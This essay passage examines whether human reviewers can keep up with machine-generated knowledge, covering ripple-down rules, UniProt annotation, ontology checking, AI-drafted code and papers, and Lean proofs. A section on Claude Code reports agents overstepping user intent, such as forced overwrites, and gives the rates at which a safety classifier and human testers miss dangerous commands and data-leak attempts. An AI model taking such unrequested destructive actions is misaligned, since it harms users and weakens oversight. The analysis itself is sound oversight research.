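Ripple-down rules protect the stored case, but not every patient like it. The program can check that a feature distinguishes two cases, but it relies on the expert to choose a relevant one. In the thyroid example, the pathologist could have chosen "under 40" instead of the tablets, and the program would have accepted it because age also distinguishes the man from the woman. Every untreated patient under 40 with an underactive thyroid would then have received advice about the dose of tablets they were not taking,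 including patients whose reports had previously been correct.

Even a sensible exception can give a wrong answer. A patient who started the tablets last week may still have high TSH because the hormone takes weeks to settle, and the program would now suggest that the dose is too low. Nobody would notice the mistake until such a patient came along and somebody read the report. The warnings proposed in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* would help only if the program detected that this patient differed in a way that matters.

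Features that an expert chooses may hold up better on new cases than patterns learned from a limited sample. IBM researchers tested ripple-down rules, two machine-learning methods and a commercial tool on cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like. That comparison dates from 2010, and current language models also contain a great deal of information about addresses.

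Attaching each exception to a single rule leads to repetition. For example, when blood cells break open in a sample, the potassium reading is too high, and a pathologist may have to enter this exception separately under every rule that uses potassium. With 20 such rules, the typing would take 40 minutes at most. Wrong reports are a bigger problem than the typing, because the pathologist adds each exception only after noticing a mistake.

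If people read every report and catch 60% of the mistakes, they miss an average of 0.67 wrong reports before they catch one, or about 13 across all 20 rules. If they read a random fifth of the reports, they catch 12% of all mistakes, and about 147 wrong reports go out before the last exception is in place. Laboratories choose which kinds of report to check, so the real number could be much lower or higher. A general rule about damaged samples would have needed only one correction, but it could have caused the kind of interference that made GARVAN-ES1 hard to maintain. The rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 had fewer rules than the original, so at least in that case repetition did not make the knowledge base larger.

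### Where the method fits

Pathology suits ripple-down rules unusually well because each report can be judged by itself, the data come in a fixed format, and a specialist can usually tell at a glance whether a comment is wrong. In many laboratories, specialists were already responsible for the reports, so finding mistakes was already part of their job.

XCON's task was less suitable because its answer was a whole arrangement of parts. Moving one part could force others to move, so the expert could not correct the arrangement just by choosing a different comment. Erudine, a company that used ripple-down rules to reproduce the behavior of old business software, may have had similar trouble. The appendix speculates that constructing the complex outputs was a major task for Erudine's analysts and took much more than picking out a feature.

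The recorded answer to a stored case also has to stay correct. At XCON, a new product could change the best configuration for an order that the program had handled correctly the year before. Protecting the old answer would then have preserved a mistake, so somebody would have had to review the stored cases as well as the rules.

The method has worked outside laboratories. Pharmacists use it to look for drug problems, and an online retailer's supplier had reportedly written hundreds of thousands of rules with it by 2006. But in all but one of the industrial uses the appendix lists, somebody involved had worked with ripple-down rules before. This may be because the method is hard to appreciate without trying it, as the appendix suggests, or because it takes an experienced person to fit it to a new task. Compton, Peters and colleagues left open whether experts in other fields would keep adding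 knowledge for years as the pathologists did.

In all these systems, people wrote the corrections. If a machine proposed an exception, the reviewer would see "takes thyroid tablets" or "under 40" without first working out what was wrong with the report. Deciding whether that feature is the real reason could take much longer than a minute or two. A program could test the proposal on every stored case in seconds, but both exceptions would pass if the only stored case was the 61-year-old woman's.

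## Whether people can review rules and samples in place of single items

A pathologist adds a ripple-down rule to correct a report known to be wrong. Curators of protein databases also approve rules, but software then applies each rule to thousands of proteins that nobody has studied, so the curators often have no known answer to check the results against.

Reading every entry instead would be impossible. In January 2026 the protein database UniProt held 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, according to a release notice from Japan's DNA data bank, DDBJ (2026). The reviewed entries make up Swiss-Prot, and software fills in the rest. The reviewed share fell from 3.06% in September 2011, as reported in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012), to 0.28% in January 2026.

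The share would be even lower if UniProt had not begun excluding some proteins. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024, *UniProt*) counted about 246 million entries in the database. UniProt (2025) then announced on its blog that, from the first release of 2026, it would limit unreviewed entries mainly to proteins from selected representative genomes. The total fell by about 43 million. Many of the excluded proteins were near-copies of others, and users can still find them in an archive, so the change reduced the number of entries per curator with little loss to users.

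An entry can be marked "reviewed" even if no curator has read it recently. By November 2026 there were 576,073 reviewed entries, and UniProt (2026) reports revising the annotations of 506,048 of them since the previous release. Curators could not have reread half a million entries in a few months, so most of these revisions must have been bulk updates.

### What an annotation records

The Gene Ontology is a controlled list of terms for what gene products, mostly proteins, do in a cell. Its three parts cover the task a protein performs, the larger process it contributes to and the place where it works. An annotation links one gene product to one term. For example, *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2025) shows that the human protein napsin A has an annotation to "surfactant homeostasis", the process that maintains the fluid lining of the lungs.

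Each annotation has an evidence code. Škunca and colleagues sort the codes into three groups:

| Group | What a person judged | Example codes |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | An experiment in a published paper | IDA, IMP |
| Curated without an experiment | Other evidence, such as a similar sequence or a review article | ISS, TAS, RCA |
| Electronic | Nothing about this particular annotation | IEA |

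In 2012 more than 98% of annotations were electronic. The electronic ones all had the code IEA, whether software had copied them from a curator's keyword or inferred them by comparing genomes. Škunca and colleagues recommended separate codes because these methods differed in quality and many users ignored the field that identified the method.

### One rule, 13,000 predictions

*Shared resources, shared costs* explains how software annotates proteins that nobody has reviewed. The software groups closely related proteins that curators have described well, finds what their descriptions have in common and copies that to their unreviewed relatives.

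In UniRule, one of UniProt's two rule systems, a typical rule might assign a specific name and chemical reaction to any bacterial protein that matches the sequence pattern of a certain enzyme family. Curators also use such rules to check reviewed entries for consistency, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. A mismatch can expose a mistake in either the entry or the rule.

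Approving one rule can affect many entries. *Testing the Capability of Embedding-Based Alignments on the GST Superfamily Classification* collected unreviewed entries named as glutathione transferases, a family of enzymes that help detoxify cells. Two rules routinely assign that name. After removing entries with warnings and those nearly identical to its reference proteins, the study had 79,268 left.

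ARBA, UniProt's other system, generates its own rules. Bateman and colleagues report that when UniProt gave it a new set of protein family patterns, it immediately produced 9,141 rules and 119,579,654 predictions, or about 13,000 predictions per rule. A curator who spent an hour on each rule would need 4.6 years of full-time work to review them all, while spending 30 seconds on each prediction would take the same curator about 500 years.

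People can review rules only when a system has rules they can read. UniProt has also used ProtNLM, a Google language model that predicts a protein's name directly from its sequence, to name more than 28 million proteins previously labeled "uncharacterized". A curator can read the conditions of a UniRule and notice that one is too broad, but ProtNLM has no such conditions, so people have to judge it by testing its output.

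### When a rule is wrong

If 1% of the 9,141 rules were wrong about every protein they match, they would add about 1.2 million wrong predictions. Reviewing predictions one at a time and wrongly approving 1% of them would add the same number, but those errors would be scattered. A bad rule makes the same error for all the relatives in a protein family, so a researcher who checks one protein against the others will find that they agree.

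Škunca and colleagues describe three proteins that software had annotated with "kinase activity", the ability to attach phosphate groups to other molecules, because they matched patterns in InterPro, a database of protein families. Curators later recorded that the proteins lack this activity. Škunca and colleagues also found that annotations placing proteins in the cell membrane because of InterPro patterns were unreliable across several releases. This fits an earlier finding that such patterns can match a short, common segment in unrelated proteins.

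In another case, curators had written rules for families of microbial proteins. Many of the rules applied only to certain groups of organisms, but the software that converted them into Gene Ontology annotations left those limits out. The maintainers later revised the conversion to make more cautious predictions, which removed many annotations at once. Reviewers who had approved the original rules would not have seen this problem, because it came from how another program used the rules.

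People can make the same kind of mistake by trusting a source. The code RCA means a curator reviewed a computational analysis. The database removed many mouse annotations with this code because of doubts about the results in some of the papers behind them, though each annotation may have matched its paper.

Because a rule covers many entries, it also makes errors easier to correct. An earlier description of the database, also titled *UniProt*, discusses METTL14, a protein that researchers first reported to be an enzyme that attaches methyl groups. Later work cast doubt on this, and curators added a warning to the reviewed entry. Correcting that entry keeps software from using an overly broad pattern to copy the claim to related proteins in other species. But researchers who have already downloaded a wrong annotation may never learn of the correction.

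### Rules compared with item-by-item approval

Škunca and colleagues wanted to know how often electronic annotations were right. Testing them in the laboratory would have cost too much, so they used experiments that other people had published. They took the annotations in a January 2008 release and checked which ones new experiments had confirmed or contradicted by January 2011, and which ones the database had removed. Their "reliability" is the number confirmed divided by the total number confirmed, contradicted or removed.

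Average reliability was 0.52 for electronic annotations and 0.33 for annotations that curators made without experimental evidence. Leaving out the RCA annotations, which included the batch of doubtful mouse data, raised the curators' average to 0.58.

Reliability is better for comparing methods than for estimating an error rate. It counts only annotations that are confirmed or removed, so a reliability of 0.52 does not mean that 48% of all annotations were wrong. If five of 100 annotations are confirmed, five are removed and 90 are unchanged, reliability is 0.5 even if all 90 are correct. Some removals also followed a change of policy, and experimenters seldom publish the finding that a protein lacks a function.

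The most useful comparison for human review is with annotations coded ISS, which were based on a similar sequence and approved by a curator. Electronic annotations were slightly less reliable than ISS annotations for biological processes and slightly more reliable for molecular functions and locations. Having a person approve each annotation took far more work but seems to have added little reliability.

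Most of the electronic annotations depended on keywords, family patterns or rules that curators had prepared, so the result supports reviewing rules in place of items more than it supports doing without reviewers. However, the study covered only 12 well-studied species. Most electronic annotations are for proteins from other species, where there are fewer experiments to reveal a bad rule.

### What a sample can find

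Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014), in *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, checked a sample of facts from two databases, one on the bacterium *E. coli* and one on the yeast *Candida*. Checkers who did not work for the database they were checking picked up to five facts about each randomly chosen gene and looked for them in the cited papers. Curators had extracted these facts themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well people review machine proposals.

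The checkers examined 633 facts and flagged 21. After a second look, they counted 10 as errors, or 1.6% of the facts examined. Of the 11 cases they dropped, four were true facts with a wrong or incomplete citation, and in some others the checker had overlooked the fact in the paper. In one of the real errors, a single part of a transport protein was assigned the function of the whole assembly. In another case, a curator had relied on a confusing summary in the text and missed the figure that contradicted it.

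User complaints would have revealed very few of these errors. The *E. coli* database received about one error report every two months. If it contained 100,000 facts, which is an invented number, the 1.4% error rate in its sample would mean 1,400 errors, and at that pace users would take more than 230 years to report them all. Nineteen programs also checked the database for problems such as impossible numbers and invalid references, but Keseler and colleagues thought such programs were unlikely to find the factual errors that their checkers found.

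The result depends on what counts as an error. *Curating the innate immunity interactome* describes a dispute over databases of protein interactions. Critics suggested that close to 50% of entries were wrong, while the databases' own consortium put the figure at 2–9%. The critics relied partly on the low overlap between databases, but curators had divided up the literature among the databases to avoid duplicating work.

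Keseler and colleagues did not count omissions, which can be more common than false statements. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (2026) reported that curators who went through the literature on 10 microbial genomes changed an average of 25.6% of the protein names, and that for about 13% of proteins the change added information about function. The study comes from BioCyc's own curators, who have a stake in showing that their work matters, and a more informative name does not imply that the old one was false. But a sample that only tested whether existing statements were true would have missed most of these changes.

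A random sample of 633 facts gives about the same precision for a database of 200 million facts as for one of 100,000. Reviewers can therefore estimate an average with little work, but sampling is a poor way to find a bad rule. A rule that affects 13,000 of UniProt's 203 million entries has only about a 4% chance of appearing in such a sample.

Sampling each rule separately works much better. If a rule is wrong about 5% of the proteins it matches, a checker who examines 59 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Checking 59 proteins for each of ARBA's 9,141 new rules would mean about 540,000 checks. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 2.2 years, compared with 500 years to read everything.

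The 30 seconds applies only if the checker can look up the right answer. A protein that nobody has studied has no such answer, so checkers can test a rule only on the proteins it covers that have been studied experimentally. UniProt did something similar when it invited machine-learning researchers to predict which parts of proteins bind metals and gave them a test set of a million proteins. Bateman and colleagues report that every team's predictions contained many false positives.

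### Whether curators keep up by choosing papers

Even good rules depend on curators to keep reading new experiments. Poux and colleagues report that Swiss-Prot's curators evaluated 50,000–70,000 papers a year to find the 8,000–10,000 they fully processed. The researchers think the curators can keep up because few papers are relevant.

Some of the curators' reasons for rejecting papers are easy to accept. More than 22,000 articles mentioned the protein Ki-67, and most used it only as a marker of dividing cells. For spastin, a protein involved in a hereditary nerve disease, they set aside 77 papers that repeated known facts. They also passed over a paper linking the gene *DENND1B* to asthma because the evidence was thin, but added it in 2016 after other groups published supporting results.

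The claim that 2–3% of papers are relevant has a weaker basis. In a random sample of 500 papers, 10 were worth curating in full. The 95% interval is about 1.0% to 3.6%, or 10,000 to 36,000 relevant papers out of a million a year. The curators could therefore have been keeping up with nearly all the relevant papers or missing about three-quarters of them.

The study's figures can also be used to estimate how many curators it would take to catch up. In six months, five curators evaluated 4,680 papers and found 814 that were relevant and new to the database. If they worked on nothing else, they spent about six hours per new paper, including the time spent rejecting others. At that rate, covering the 20,000–25,000 relevant papers that Poux and colleagues estimate would take 61 to 77 full-time curators, compared with 25 to 31 for the number the team was processing. *Bioinformatics on a national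 scale* put the number of curators in the Swiss part of the team at about 40. The "reasonable increase in funding" that Poux and colleagues asked for would have had to more than double the staff time spent on papers.

That does not seem to have happened. Swiss-Prot cited 306,849 different references in October 2025, according to UniProt (2025), and 314,855 in November 2026. This net gain of about 8,000 in just over a year is at the bottom of the range Poux and colleagues gave for the years before 2017. The literature has grown since then, so curators probably cover a smaller share of it, unless more of the literature is now repetitive.

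Baumgartner and colleagues had taken the opposite position in a 2007 paper that Škunca and colleagues cite, *Manual curation is not sufficient for annotation of genomic databases*. Their position is hard to dispute if the goal is to annotate every protein. Swiss-Prot gained 2,412 entries between October 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, reviewing the 202 million unreviewed entries would take nearly 90,000 years.

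The two positions are compatible because one is based on a count of papers and the other on a count of proteins. Most proteins in UniProt are known only from a genome sequence, so there is no paper for a curator to read. For those proteins, UniProt needs enough curated relatives to support good rules, and it can have them without ever reviewing most of its entries. For example, Bateman and colleagues report that 231,709 reviewed entries have annotations for chemical reactions, as do 28 million unreviewed entries, about 121 for each reviewed one.

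Curation scales here only because curators no longer try to approve each entry. Their work grows with the number of distinct discoveries, and software applies the results to many more proteins. Swiss-Prot still has too few curators even to cover the discoveries.

### What a reasoner rejects before anyone reads it

Ontologies can also be checked without a reviewer's time by a reasoner, a program that works out what follows from an ontology's logical statements and reports contradictions. The Cell Ontology, a controlled list of cell types, once stated that taste receptor cells are part of the tongue, but insects and other arthropods have taste receptor cells and no tongue.

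Editors now record which groups of animals have or lack a given cell type. If taste receptor cells occur in arthropods and are always part of a tongue, and tongues occur only in chordates (the group that includes vertebrates), then some arthropods must be chordates. The ontology treats arthropods and chordates as separate groups, so the reasoner flags the statement and an editor can fix it before adding it.

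A reasoner, like Cyc's contradiction checker and Wikidata's constraints, misses errors that do not conflict with anything already recorded. For example, it would accept a statement that human taste receptor cells are in the ear unless other statements ruled that out.

How much this matters depends on how many constraints people have written. In *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that only 26 of the 11,454 terms in the Disease Ontology were involved in strong constraints, such as a statement that two categories cannot overlap. In Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy, 973 of about 10,500 terms were.

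They used automatic checks to improve definitions written by two fairly small language models. A model wrote a definition and then converted it into formal statements, such as "part of" a particular bone. Software checked that every term and relation in those statements existed in the ontology. If one was missing, the model received an explanation and tried again, up to five times. A reasoner then checked the drafts that passed for contradictions.

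| Test set | Model | First drafts that failed the term check | Still failing after retries | Contradictions among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease Ontology, 2024 additions | Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 37.8% | 0 |
| Disease Ontology, 2024 additions | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.7% | 45.7% | 0 |
| Uberon terms with strong constraints | Qwen2.5-14B | 52.3% | 2.5% | 4 of 949 |
| Uberon terms with strong constraints | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0% | 2.3% | 12 of 951 |

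On the Uberon terms, the retries reduced the number of failing Qwen drafts from about 509 to 24. If a curator takes five minutes to read each draft, which is a guess, this would save about 40 hours of reading definitions that could not have been added as written.

The definitions did not necessarily become more accurate. Their word overlap with the curators' definitions was 0.307, on a scale from 0 to 1, both before and after the retries. A model can pass the check by replacing a nonexistent term with a real but wrong one. The formal statements were also a poor guide to the definitions. Before any retries, only about 11% of the statements extracted from Qwen's Uberon drafts matched those in the ontology.

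When the reasoner found a contradiction, the model revised the formal statements but not the written definition. This reduced Llama's contradictions from 12 to 2, but in some of the repaired cases the definition, which is the text people read, could still contain the claim that caused the contradiction. Finding zero contradictions in the Disease Ontology also gives little reassurance, because the reasoner had almost no constraints to check there.

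These checks are still worth running because they take little human time. But they remove the errors that software can recognize, so the errors left in the curator's queue are rarer and more plausible. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of such errors.

### How AI agents edit the Cell Ontology

The Cell Ontology had 3,228 terms in December 2025, and its editors now have AI agents draft many of the changes. In the process Tan and colleagues describe, somebody requests a new term, and an editor decides whether the term belongs in the ontology. If the request needs support from the literature, an AI search tool drafts a definition with references. The editor then checks the references and removes claims that are irrelevant or that the references don't support.

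A coding agent, GitHub Copilot, then changes the ontology's files and submits the changes as a pull request, a set of edits awaiting approval. Automatic checks test the edits for structural and logical errors. A curator then reviews them and has the agent revise them until they are acceptable.

Curators reviewing a pull request can also see a plain-language summary of how it would change the classification of other cells. This addresses a problem that MYCIN's experts had, since they couldn't tell from a rule's text what effects it would have elsewhere. The effects can be large. When editors stopped classifying endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as a kind of epithelial cell, more than 40 cell types moved within the classification.

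By the time Tan and colleagues wrote, the editors had merged 73 of Copilot's pull requests. This shows that the process works for routine edits, but the count does not measure how many drafts the curators rejected or errors they missed. Tan and colleagues write that AI tools speed up drafting, but they do not report how long reviews took. The ontology is now released about once a month instead of once or twice a year, but they attribute this to a standard set of maintenance tools.

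They also report that editors had accepted 434 of 607 AI-written descriptions of cell types, or 71%. The rest were waiting for further review, and other experts had already checked all the descriptions, so this is not an ordinary approval rate. (The paper gives the number waiting as 183, which would make the total 617.) Editors rejected a description only if it contained a clear error or merely listed the subtypes of a very general cell type.

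The team has built another agent, CLARA, to check each claim in a definition against the papers it cites. In a pilot with 689 claims, its precision and recall were both above 0.9. How useful these scores are depends on whether they measure finding supported claims or unsupported ones. If 5% of claims were unsupported, a program that labeled every claim supported would have a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1 at finding supported claims, but would catch no errors. The editors plan to run CLARA on every proposed change before a person sees it. Testing it on seeded errors first would show how many unsupported claims it catches.

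For now, the editors can review every change. They have added or revised about 1,100 definitions since 2019, or roughly 160 a year, so spending an hour reviewing each one would take one person a month per year. The review is worth the time because research databases use the same terms to label cells in many datasets. If agents increased the number of changes a hundredfold, the same review would take about eight people working full time.

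## Whether the pattern reappears with AI-written code, proofs and papers

The Cell Ontology's editors can read every change because they handle only about three a week. Anthropic's engineers have far more to read. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) put the share at 80% in June. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to an account of the filing on a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

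Workplaces like this offer a test of the view that the old records are a poor guide to current AI. If that view is right, either AI help should let people keep up with the extra work, or review should fail in ways not seen in the older projects.

### Forty-five times as much code

Suppose that in 2024 a colleague needed half an hour to review one engineer's code for the day. At 45 times the volume and the same pace, the review would take 22.5 hours. A colleague who now spent four hours a day on it would have to read more than five times as fast to cover everything. Some of the new code may need little reading, and AI tools can summarize changes, but engineers cannot be checking each line as they did in 2024.

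The filing's figures measure output, so they don't show how carefully anyone read the code or how many faults got through. Like the number of assertions in Cyc, the amount of code can be a misleading measure. A program can write ten lines where one would do, so 45 times the code isn't necessarily 45 times the work.

### Pull requests from strangers

Open-source projects review code in public, so outsiders can see their backlogs. Anyone can send a pull request to Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data, and its maintainers decide whether to accept it. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026), a maintainer's account, reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of people sending their first pull request each month more than tripled from June to October, and one account opened 12 pull requests in under three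 hours.

The average time contributors wait is roughly the number of open requests divided by the number closed per day, so the wait can shorten even as the backlog grows. If DataFusion closed 20 requests a day (an invented figure), 300 open requests would mean a wait of 15 days and 500 would mean 25. If the maintainers had doubled their pace to 40 a day as the backlog grew from 300 to 500, the wait would have fallen from 15 days to 12.5.

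Lamb's account is clearer about the depth of review. Lamb used to feel that every contributor deserved a proper review, because the effort of opening a pull request showed commitment. That stopped making sense once a short prompt to a coding agent could produce a pull request. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) explains that the project introduced limits on open pull requests in October, and that Lamb decided to concentrate on contributions from people who use the software.

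Reviewers had also relied on other cues. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research finding that acceptance depends partly on a contributor's reputation and responsiveness during review. Responsiveness is now a poor cue, since Lamb often receives what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. Each reply also gives the reviewer more to read, which a rejected Freebase statement never did.

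Reviewers were scarce before AI-generated contributions arrived. The developers of Godot, an open-source game engine, attribute much of their backlog to the small number of people qualified to review code, and report that AI-generated contributions have made the backlog worse.

DataFusion's maintainers are turning work away, as Wikidata volunteers did when they refused a bulk upload from Freebase, and Lamb does not describe the maintainers approving work unread. The faults are harder to see than Freebase's, where anyone could tell that Boston is not a person. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has, and a reviewer can recognize that only by knowing what the users need.

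### What a 97% approval rate concealed

Coding agents also ask people to make much smaller decisions. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file, which could mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Earlier in 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports 97%.

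Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. But most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate alone can't establish that. An experiment with seeded errors is much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

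Most refusals in everyday use probably have reasons other than danger, such as a user wanting the task done differently. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and refused nothing else, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all requests were dangerous, which is hard to believe.

The testers missed far more than people do when searching for rare targets in a laboratory. People in a laboratory know they are looking for a target, whereas the testers were trying to get some coding done. The testers may also have been less careful because the projects were not their own. Real users have more to lose, but real dangers may be less obvious than the planted ones.

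Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse close to that later share, 3%, of all requests, so by then the testers may hardly have been telling dangerous commands from safe ones. No one measured reviewer fatigue this directly for the older knowledge bases. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

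Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. Approving a plan is like approving a Wikidata bot, since one decision covers many later actions. A rejection may just mean that the user wanted something else. Finding out how many faulty plans users accept would require planting some bad ones.

### Users who stop approving

Many people stop deciding on individual requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the share is above 40% among users with 750 or more sessions. The rate at which users interrupt Claude also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

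With automatic approval, unlike rubber-stamping, the user never sees a request to approve. Coverage in the earlier formulas drops to zero, so the detection rate no longer matters. The extra interruptions suggest that some experienced users watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, much as Wikidata's patrollers check edits that are already live. The figures can't show how often these users step in too late.

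The figures also don't prove that experience makes people more trusting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, says that part of the change may come from users setting up the product the way they prefer. People who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may also have quit long before their 750th session.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This matches the bottleneck forecast more closely than Wikidata's record does, because users had more requests than they wanted to read and either approved them with little thought or exempted whole classes of them from review.

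### An automated approver

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks potentially harmful actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action.

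| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed by the classifier | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% | 86% |
| Real cases of Claude overstepping (earlier version) | 52 | 17% | not given |
| Artificial attempts to leak data (earlier version) | 1,000 | 5.7% | not given |

Keeping the testers as a second check would have barely improved detection. They refused six of the 116 planted commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

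The 52 real cases are a more realistic test, but there are so few that the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out harm that went unnoticed, because Anthropic found these cases when an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a forced update that overwrites earlier work.

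Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, but that alone can't explain a gap as large as the one in the experiment.

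Auto mode partly follows the plan of leaving exceptions to people. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones (the false-alarm rate in an earlier test). About 18% of blocked actions would be dangerous, so a person who saw only blocked actions would have good reason to read them.

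The time saved also creates review work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

### Two papers a month

arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. By September 2026 the number had nearly doubled again, to 40,363, and those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives these figures and announces a limit of two submissions per person per calendar month from October 1. arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

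arXiv's volunteer moderators do not referee papers. They check whether a submission meets basic standards of scholarship and interest, which takes much less time than checking a proof or an experiment, and they still could not keep up. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small share of authors were using a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with low-quality papers. Other authors could wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv had already restricted review articles in computer science, required new authors to find an endorser and threatened one-year bans for careless use of AI.

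Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but the daily average rose only about 1% because October is a day longer. A limit per person doesn't limit the total if more people submit. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach October's total.

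The rise doesn't prove that the limit failed, because the total might have been higher without it. arXiv's aim was to share moderators' time more fairly. Judging whether the limit did so would require knowing how long ordinary authors waited before and after October 1, and how many papers the most prolific ones had been sending.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record to what its moderators have time for, even when people use AI to do good research faster. Rejected papers also count toward the two-paper limit. Wikidata's refusal of the Freebase upload had a similar drawback, but arXiv's limit is milder because authors can choose which papers to send, and will presumably send their best.

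AI has also begun to check papers. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) how colleagues run drafts through a model before posting them. AI searches for counterexamples in mathematics papers from arXiv gave these results:

| Worst problem found | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
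|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording that leaves a literal gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Error that affects a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last row compares 39 papers with two, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but chance alone would seldom produce one this large. A plausible cause is that authors checked their own drafts, probably with models similar to the one that counted the errors. They would then have removed the errors that such models can detect, while any that the models miss would remain in both groups and be counted in neither. Human referees could estimate how many errors the models miss by reading a random sample of the papers in which AI found none.

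### What Lean checks and what it leaves

Mathematicians can avoid this uncertainty about proofs by writing them for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The author states the theorem and every step in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions and results it already has. A reviewer then doesn't need to read the proof, even if an AI wrote thousands of lines of it.

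Somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A person might write it as "for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4." On paper that is right, because primes greater than 2 cannot differ by 1.

In Lean, however, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 11 is 0. Whenever p is the smaller prime, (p − q)² is 0 and the condition holds, no matter how far apart the primes are. The formal statement therefore means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it, and a reader who trusted the label would believe somebody had proved the twin prime conjecture.

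Reading a statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading a long proof. This improves on checks such as Wikidata's constraints, which could not certify that an entry followed from others. But the remaining errors are in the statement and definitions, which people have to judge, and those errors can look ordinary.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this specification problem one of the main weaknesses of automated proof. They were responding to OpenAI's release, in October 2026, of 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They argue that a result becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that large numbers of manuscripts will exhaust the attention this requires.

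If we guess that a specialist needs two weeks per manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 30 person-years. Mathematicians could manage that once, especially for solutions to problems they care about, but not every month. The mathematicians' argument is about understanding, though, and a correct proof that few people have read can still be useful to someone who needs the result.

### mathlib's queue

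Lean's shared library, mathlib, shows roughly how much reviewing remains after a machine has checked the proofs. Rothgang's *Growing mathlib* reports 230,000 theorems and 650 contributors but only 53 reviewers, 26 of whom are maintainers, who can accept contributions. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* reports just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, which is about 77 per maintainer.

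If each review takes an hour, which is another guess, 77 pull requests would take about two weeks of full-time work. But the maintainers are volunteers with other things to do, some requests need several rounds of review, and new ones keep arriving.

Lean spares these reviewers the problem that made GARVAN-ES1 so hard to maintain. Software rebuilds the library with each proposed change and rejects any change that breaks an existing proof, so reviewers don't have to search 230,000 theorems for damage. A bad definition can still spread, because later theorems that use it will pass every check even though they are about the wrong thing.

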